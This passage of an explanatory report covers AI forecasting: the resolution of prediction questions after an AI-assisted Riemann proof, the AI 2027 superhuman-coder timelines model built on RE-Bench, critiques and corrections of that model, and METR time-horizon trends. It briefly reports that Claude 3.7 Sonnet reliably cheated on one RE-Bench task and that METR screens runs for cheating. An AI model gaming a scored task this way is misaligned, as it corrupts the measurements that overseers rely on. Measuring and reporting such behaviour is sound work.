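| LEAP | Solves it or substantially assists | Clay Mathematics Institute | Probably, but not before the end of 2028 |
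| Metaculus, opened in 2024 | Operates independently | Peer-reviewed journal | No, because Alpöge guided the work |
| Market with a June 2025 deadline | Primary solver, with human direction allowed | Two reputable papers | Too late, but a similar question might count it |

LEAP leaves the meaning of "substantially assist" to five specialists, who would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". By Alpöge's account, the AI's part would easily meet that standard.

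Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is much stricter. Forecasters seem to have taken this into account, since in November 2025 their median for this question was June 2035, nearly four years later than their median for the next solution to a Millennium problem by anyone, human or machine. The Riemann proof fails the independence condition, however impressive Claude's part in it was. Peer review is another obstacle, and it has little to do with ability, because referees would have to read an argument that Lean has already checked.

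The market *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* required that mathematicians credit the AI as the "primary solver", instead of requiring independence and recognition by Clay. This criterion is closer to what most people want to know, but it can be hard to judge. For the Riemann proof, a ruling would depend on how much weight to give Alpöge's choice of setting, which is difficult to assess without the logs.

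*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) covers only the next problem to be solved, and in November 2025 its 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve it. That problem was Navier–Stokes, so going by the word "next" in the title, the Riemann hypothesis doesn't affect the answer, even though it was more famous and widely thought to be much harder.

### Why some people take the proof as a warning

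Yudkowsky reacted to the proof with alarm. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but the same production line might be able to enrich it further.

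His other argument is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. In 2024, for example, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. This matters because AI had solved many open problems by November, and a skeptic could say that these were simply the ones that happened to be easy for machines. People had also named other problems in advance, including P versus NP, which is still open and asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But so few problems are this famous that luck in the choice of problem explains much less than it would for one success among hundreds.

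Another way to play down the result is to say the hypothesis must have been easier than people thought. Häggström cites a fellow AI safety researcher, Nate Soares, who accepts this but adds that far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. Häggström thinks AI might be able to start improving itself within months, because mathematics and AI research require many of the same skills.

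Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the ability needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. An AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In terms of Bayes' rule, the two sides disagree about the probability that AI would have proved the hypothesis by now if self-improving AI were not near. Yudkowsky's argument implies that this probability is very low. Those who think mathematics is a special case would put it much higher, mainly because proofs are so easy to check.

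### Why verifiable tasks fall first

A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked easily and reliably, for example by running tests or a proof checker. Such tasks give AI an advantage at several points, beginning with training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the best ones. A computer can score millions of attempts at a problem with a known answer, whereas a person has to read a business plan to score it and may reward one that only sounds good. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that language models were weak at proofs and that their training relied heavily on problems with short answers. The proof checker Lean lets a computer score whole proofs as well.

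A checker is also useful after training, when a model works on a new problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts is right is

1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

A perfect checker then picks out a correct attempt. Without a checker, a randomly chosen attempt has only the original 0.1% chance of being correct. When correct attempts are rare, even a small error rate in the checker removes most of the benefit of checking. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts would let through about 50 wrong answers along with five right ones, so an answer that passed would have only a 9% chance of being correct.

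Checking matters even more for long arguments. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and a chain of 1,000 steps has almost none. With a checker, the model can find a faulty step and repair it before building on it. Neuroskeptic describes how Lean allows an AI to prove small results one at a time and use them in later proofs. The published Riemann proof contains only the ideas that passed this process, probably after a vast number of failures.

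In most of science, no program can check whether an idea is right. A biologist has to run an experiment, which may take months and still give an ambiguous result. Neuroskeptic therefore expects faster progress in physics, where getting the mathematics right is a large part of the work, than in biology or neuroscience, where a missing proof almost never holds researchers back.

The 2025 Olympiad result complicates this explanation. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal proof tools. Training can therefore work with an imperfect checker. Olympiad proofs are still fairly easy to grade, since experts with a marking guide will nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct. They would agree much less often on whether a research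 project was worth starting.

### What evidence would separate the two views

Yudkowsky's claim covers only things that people can test, so an AI that proves theorems but plans weddings badly would not refute it. The main question is how much of AI research is testable. A computer can measure within hours whether a change makes a program faster or a small model more accurate. But an improvement to a small model may disappear in a large one, and testing it at full scale takes an expensive training run. Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing this way.

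More proofs would do little to settle this disagreement, because both sides expect them. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. A resolution would be another extraordinary result on a task that a computer can check.

The logs of the Riemann proof would be more informative. If Claude needed few attempts to find the main ideas, it probably has a kind of mathematical judgment that could also be useful where checking is slow or expensive. If it needed an enormous number, its success depended more on the checker, and the same approach would be harder to apply to experiments that cost millions of dollars each.

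The most direct evidence would come from AI research itself, such as how much computing power developers need to train a model to a fixed level of ability. A sharp fall in that amount, traceable to ideas proposed by AI, would support Yudkowsky and Häggström. If AI kept proving famous theorems for another two years while the computing power needed fell only at its old rate, mathematics would look much more like a special case.

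## AI 2027: from an AI research benchmark to a superhuman coder

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, one of the best-known AI forecasts. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading AI company and then advances to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the first step. It starts by estimating when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks that a computer can score, and then adds the time needed for everything the benchmark leaves out.

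### What RE-Bench measures

METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) to measure how far AI can automate AI research. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as speeding up code that runs on a graphics chip or fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2. Each problem comes with working code and a scoring function, and the goal is to improve the score as much as possible.

The raw scores are in different units, so METR converts them to a common scale. According to Epoch AI, the starting code scores 0 and a baseline set by human experts scores 1. In an invented example with a linear scale, the starting script takes 300 seconds and the experts' version takes 100. A version that takes 150 seconds scores (300 − 150) ÷ (300 − 100) = 0.75, and one that takes 60 seconds scores 1.2. The overall score is the average across the problems.

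The median score was 0.12 for people who spent two hours on a problem and 0.66 for those who spent eight. In April 2025, the best AI system, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 using best-of-*k*, a method in which the AI makes many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lifland and Jurkovic accept this as fair, as long as the attempts cost no more than paying a person to do the task, because people could also check their scores as they worked.

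The AI 2027 forecast uses only five of the seven problems. It excludes one because a lucky guess could score well on it, which best-of-*k* would exploit, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

Lifland and Jurkovic treat a score of 1.5 as saturation. METR's researchers had estimated the highest achievable score on each of the seven problems, and the midpoints of those estimates average 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a slightly lower figure to be sure it was achievable. They estimate that 1.5 beats about 95% of the human attempts and is roughly what the best human would average with eight hours per problem.

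### The definition of a superhuman coder

A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent completes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must do the coding in every researcher's specialty. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, each finishing a job in one hour that takes its best engineer 30 hours.

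The coding tasks include building an experiment that someone has already designed, but not designing it or deciding whether it is worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the "research taste" of a typical researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require it. In principle, then, a superhuman coder would automate one large part of AI research and leave the rest to people.

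### Forecasting when RE-Bench saturates

Scores on a benchmark often follow a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then slowly again as they approach a ceiling:

score at time *t* = *U* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *U* is the ceiling, *m* is the date when the score passes half the ceiling, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted this curve to the record scores on RE-Bench. They did not know the true ceiling, so they used a normal distribution centered on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Raising or lowering the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the saturation date by roughly six months.

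The fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Jurkovic gave an 80% chance that saturation would come between August 2025 and November 2026. Lifland's interval was much wider, from September 2025 to January 2031. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave the same interval as Lifland.

### Seven gaps after saturation

An AI that scored 1.5 would have shown that it can handle short, self-contained problems where it can check its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic list seven gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder. Each gap has a milestone that is strictly harder than the one before, so AI has to pass them in order. They estimated how many months each gap would take to cross if AI kept progressing at its 2024 pace.

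| Gap | What AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Complete software projects that take a person about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Work across files with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
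| Specialization | Do the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Meet the full definition | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first row has the most explicit calculation behind it. Lifland guessed that an AI at saturation would complete eight-hour tasks 60% of the time, which he converted into an 80% time horizon of about two and a half hours. The horizon needed for the milestone ranges from eight to 1,000 hours, with a central value of about 90. Getting from two and a half hours to 90 takes about five doublings, or 15 months at the central estimate of three months per doubling. The simulation also allowed the doublings to speed up or slow down, and produced medians of 18 months for Lifland and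 16 for Jurkovic.

The other estimates depend more on intuition. For large codebases, Lifland judged the increase in size to be equivalent to two doublings, or six months, then halved that because nothing else about the task would get harder. For feedback, he estimated how much AI performance drops without best-of-*k*, scaled that up for tasks that are very hard to evaluate, and scaled it down for progress already made in closing the earlier gaps. He then used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges. Jurkovic started with a range of 12 to 24 months for feedback and expected earlier progress to cover about half of it. That implies six to 12 months, but his median was three.

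FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, even though its forecasters expected the task-length gap to close faster. Feedback accounts for about 12 months of the difference, the largest share. In the original RE-Bench experiments, AI agents checked their scores about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and much of the agents' success came from adjusting the starting settings. FutureSearch doubted that AI would soon plan as well as a person without such constant feedback. It also pointed out that real projects have dozens of stakeholders with unclear, changing goals.

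They argued that AI working on a large codebase might have to understand a million lines to make the right change, and that fixing a bug in old code may be harder than writing new code. They barely disagreed with the others about parallel projects or specialization.

The milestones are concrete enough to test in principle. But Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that no existing benchmark could show when AI had passed them, because AI would already have saturated every relevant one by then.

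### Why the medians do not simply add up

The total in the last row differs from the model's median forecast, partly because the estimates are lopsided. Lifland's 80% interval for the cost and speed gap runs from 1 to 48 months, with a median of 6.9, so closing the gap could easily take years longer than the median but at most about seven months less.

In an invented example, two gaps are each equally likely to last two, six or 18 months. Each gap's median is six months, so the medians add up to 12. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 4, 8, 8, 12, 20, 20, 24, 24 and 36 months. Their median is 20, because one long gap is enough to make the total long. If the two gaps always last equally long, the only possible totals are 4, 12 and 36 months, and the median is 12, the same as the sum of the medians.

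Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one ability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. This keeps the median of the total closer to the sum of the medians than independence would. It also makes extreme totals more likely, since the gaps tend to be very short or very long together.

The gaps are measured in months at the 2024 pace, but the model assumes that better AI speeds up AI research, which brings the date forward. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) by a factor of 8.5, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. The model attributes half of all progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so Lifland's estimate makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

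The speedup grows as AI crosses the gaps. In an example that Lifland and Jurkovic give, algorithmic progress starts at 1.1 times the 2024 pace and ends at 8.5 times. The excess over 1 therefore grows 75-fold, from 0.1 to 7.5, and at a fraction *f* of the way across the multiplier is

1 + 0.1 × 75^*f*

which is 1.87 at the halfway point. With these values, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would take about 28 calendar months. The full simulation also slows growth in computing power from 2029 and subtracts up to a few months because companies have better models internally than they have released.

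| | Median from the gaps model, April 2025 | 80% interval | Median after considering other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2033 |

All but one of these medians are later than 2027, the year in the scenario's title. In the LessWrong discussion *Comments on AI 2027*, a respondent writing on behalf of the scenario's authors explains that 2027 was roughly the single most likely year for each of them. A lopsided forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half its probability on later years. The respondent adds that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the project began, and that the team kept the date after he moved his median later. Neither Jurkovic nor the FutureSearch forecasters were among the scenario's authors.

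### Amdahl's law and the missing gaps

Steve Newman's essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* calls the scenario the best-researched case for short timelines but doubts the speedups it depends on. Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

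overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If coding takes up half of AI research and becomes 30 times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 1.9 times. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. If coding were 90% of the work, the same 30-fold gain would speed up research about 7.7 times, and infinitely fast coding would speed it up 10 times. To get Lifland's 8.5 from the 30-fold gain alone, coding would have to make up about 91% of the work.

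The limit also applies to much more capable AI. An exchange titled *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives a hypothetical example in which research consists of about 200 activities. AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them, moderately superhuman at 40, and little better than people at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the work, AI can speed up research by at most 100 times.

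In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's authors replied that their analysis already accounts for such bottlenecks, but stressed how uncertain it is. The published numbers partly support this. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because experiments also need computing power. Lifland predicts only an 8.5-fold speedup and Jurkovic only a 5.5-fold speedup from a system that provides 30 times as many coders working 30 times as fast, so both expect most of the extra capacity to go to waste.

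Another defense is that AI reaches a milestone only when its weakest relevant ability is good enough. An AI that excels at most coding but cannot handle large codebases is not yet a superhuman coder, so a bottleneck inside coding delays the milestone without reducing the speedup that follows it. This defense doesn't cover bottlenecks outside coding, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. Better judgment about which experiments to run could make up for some of the waiting, but the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't include it.

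In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted that he had misunderstood parts of the model, particularly its definition of a "superhuman AI researcher". He still found the very high speedups hard to believe, but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

Newman also raised Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even when the planner allows for Hofstadter's law. For this forecast, the concern is that people will discover new gaps after AI closes the known ones. The author who replied to Newman thought this a reasonable criticism, since people who forecast by listing the remaining steps probably underestimate the time needed, as planners usually do.

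The "everything else" row is meant to cover such surprises. It makes up about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These allowances are small for a route with no precedent, and Jurkovic's is only three months.

### Errors and revisions

In May 2025, Lifland revised the model after suggestions from Peter Johnson, an outside reader. The revision delayed the median forecast from his gaps model by 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030, and his 80% interval now ran from February 2026 to 2095. The largest change, which shifted the forecast by eight months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement tends to take more research effort than the last.

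In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed a bug in the code for the speedups. The code should have made the multiplier's excess over 1 grow exponentially, but it applied the growth to the whole multiplier. In the example that runs from 1.1 to 8.5, this gave a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. With the bug, Lifland's 42.5 months would take about 22 calendar months instead of 28. The forecasters estimated that the bug changed the median in the full simulation by about nine months.

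They also corrected Lifland's reasoning about cost and speed. The definition requires more agents and faster ones, but he had reasoned about cheaper and faster ones. Applied correctly, his method would have put that gap at 0.7 to 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of about seven months.

Both errors had made the superhuman coder seem closer. Each correction is small compared with an interval that spans decades, but nine months matters for a forecast known for a specific year. By then the forecasters relied on a new model, which predicts a different milestone. The May revision had also pushed back the forecast from *AI 2027*'s other method, which extends the trend in time horizons.

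### RE-Bench and research speed by late 2026

At the end of 2025, the highest RE-Bench score was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, up from 0.61 a year earlier. If scores kept rising along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0, they would have reached 1.5 around October 2026. The forecast of saturation in 2026 therefore looks plausible, but it is unconfirmed because nobody seems to have published a later score on this scale.

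More recent results use a pass mark based on the average score of people who had eight hours. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which draws on METR's logs, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% of the time and its successor Opus 4.6 passed 97%. This pass mark is much easier to reach than a score of 1.5, since half the people who had eight hours scored 0.66 or less. Still, the results show that the best models can now match an ordinary expert on RE-Bench tasks with little difficulty.

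Evidence on the gaps is mixed. AI has made obvious progress on long tasks. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. But they have a finished program to imitate, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they could work from a vague description.

FutureSearch's concern about feedback has held up well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's newer tests, which include longer and more open-ended work. In one test, AI models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new benchmark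 called InnovationEval.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that AI hasn't mastered all of the coding either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. A superhuman coder has to run on 5% of a company's computing budget, so the cost gap may also remain.

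The research speedup, however, has arrived. Lifland and Jurkovic had expected algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster when RE-Bench was first saturated, which in their model makes overall progress about 3% to 30% faster. At first the speedup seemed to be behind the scenario's pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that it was behind, and that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

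In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI, reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers, a more demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, sometime in 2027.

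The size of the speedup is uncertain. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A small randomized trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), also found a speedup. Participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a job much like those in RE-Bench. Those using Anthropic's newer Fable 5 model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. But the trial compared two AI models on one easily scored task, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole.

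Because of bottlenecks, doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger speedup in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that AI companies also improve their models by using more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that this matters about as much as their labor. Labor then has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic gain, so a threefold gain requires nine times the labor. After allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates that labor has to speed up roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

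This bottleneck is gentler than Amdahl's law because extra labor brings smaller and smaller gains but never hits a fixed limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views. He thinks a shortage could still slow progress later, which he had always considered the more plausible version of the objection.

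If METR's estimate is roughly right, substantial acceleration did not require a superhuman coder. In the April 2025 model, an overall speedup of 1.7 corresponds to algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast. Lifland's example would place that about three-fifths of the way from saturation to the superhuman coder. Yet in the same month, OpenAI's agents still failed most of their hardest coding tasks.

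## Task length, coding speedup and revenue as signs of automated coding

*AI 2027*'s forecasters have replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a milestone that doesn't specify exact speeds or budgets. It is reached once the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders can't observe the milestone directly, and the group needs to forecast it from something measurable that rises as coding AI improves. Its December 2025 model used METR's time horizons. In August 2026 the group added the speedup that AI gives software engineers and the revenue of the leading AI company.

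### How METR measures a time horizon

METR takes its tasks from RE-Bench, from a larger collection called HCAST, and from a set of shorter software problems. It measures each task's length by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

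An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to assuming that

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is five hours and *b* is 1. On a ten-hour task, the agent's odds of success are 1 to 2, a 33% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the agent's 80% horizon is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 hours.

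Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out in a January note that an AI can get better at very hard tasks and end up with a shorter 80% horizon. If the agent in the example improved only on long tasks, the fitted curve might flatten to *b* = 0.5 while *h* rose to eight hours. Its 80% horizon would then fall to 30 minutes, even though it had not become worse at any task.

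### Recent horizons and their uncertainty

In January 2026, METR moved to a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This result surprised Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March she considered this prediction much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

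The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 launched with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. When an AI succeeds on most of the suite, a few tasks with guessed lengths determine where its curve crosses 50%, and choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

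The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the measured growth rate.

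METR has also begun to rely on other evidence. It added open-ended tests in November, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one that required scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) based its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

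### Task lengths inside AI companies

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. OpenAI and Google have since published data on the work their own staff give to agents, which allows a rough comparison.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with AI companies' internal ones. Since METR has not measured every model, he estimates the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, his estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model and 41 times Google's. He estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's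 figure and implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

An 80% horizon of 12 minutes can be consistent with the finding that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If the agents succeed 46% of the time at three hours and 80% at 12 minutes, METR's formula gives *b* ≈ 0.57 and a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. The length of task the agents can handle therefore depends heavily on how often they have to succeed. OpenAI said in September that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). That is also compatible with a short 80% horizon, because the systems could do some tasks of that length without completing 80% of them.

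Part of the gap may come from METR's statistics. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the curve doesn't account for this. A factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, and the analysis finds that the error shifts timelines by no more than about a year.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. This would matter more than his other finding, because forecasts built on horizons depend much more on the growth rate than on the current level. If real work is improving at a lower rate, the gap will keep widening and the forecast will be wrong by far more than a year. Four months at one company is too short a record to establish that, and the mix of tasks that staff delegate probably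 changes as agents improve, but the comparison is worth tracking.

### How the required horizon changes the date

In March 2025, the longest 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Turning this into a forecast requires deciding how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The table shows how long it would take to reach several possible horizons from that starting point, with a working year counted as 2,000 hours. Seven months per doubling was METR's original estimate of the trend.

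| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, at 4.5 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 10.0 | 45 | 70 |
| 1 work-year | 13.0 | 58 | 91 |
| 3 work-years | 14.6 | 65 | 102 |
| 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 | 114 |

If task length doubles every 4.5 months, a requirement of 1.5 work-months puts the Automated Coder in December 2028, while a requirement of 10 work-years puts it in April 2031. Two people who agree on all of METR's measurements could therefore have forecasts 28 months apart because they chose different requirements.

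The low end of the range is sensible because few engineers spend a year on one task that nobody could divide up. An AI that handles month-long tasks might therefore manage nearly everything if someone, or another AI, splits larger projects into pieces. The high end is also sensible, since tasks in METR's suite come with clear instructions and a way to check the result. An AI might need a horizon of years on such tasks before it could handle a month of ordinary work in a company's own code.

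Progress since March 2025 has been a little faster than the middle column assumes. In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of just over three hours for the Mythos preview. The horizon had therefore doubled about 3.6 times in 14 months, or about once every four months.

### Whether the trend is getting faster

A steady doubling time makes growth exponential. Some forecasters expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Their main argument is that an AI able to do any coding task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so on this view the doublings must speed up at some point. It also seems plausible that moving from one-year to two-year tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

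One forecasting method in *AI 2027* has a version in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings will fit within 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The AI would reach tasks of 1.5 work-months after about 29 months and 10 work-years after about 37. The choice between these thresholds therefore shifts the forecast by eight months, compared with 28 under steady doubling.

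The blogger titotal criticized this feature in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Because the curve reaches infinity at a fixed time, the forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today. In the example above, starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would delay the 1.5-month horizon by only about seven months, compared with 27 months under steady doubling. Titotal also found the arguments for such a curve weak and objected that the forecasters had not checked it against past horizons.

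The criticism of the arithmetic is correct. A forecast of this kind depends mostly on the assumed rate of speedup, for which there was very little evidence, though the criticism doesn't rule out superexponential growth. METR compared several curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

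Horizons have grown faster since then, which could be a temporary burst or a lasting tendency for doubling times to shorten. *METR Time Horizons* favors the first reading. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to companies rapidly raising the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. It expects growth to slow once that share is large, since a share cannot keep multiplying. Epoch AI also found an acceleration, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify.

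Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, which may account for some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024.

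Measuring AI against human reliability gives a much faster trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR hired, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and on that trend would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. However, METR's contractors were new to each task and had limited incentive to persist, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how often engineers fail on their own projects.

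*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale can settle the dispute, because no scale of AI capability has units that represent the same amount of improvement everywhere. That is too pessimistic for forecasting task length. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do year-long tasks can count in hours without believing that each doubling is an equal step in ability, but does need some reason to expect future doublings to take about as long as past ones.

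### The AI Futures Model

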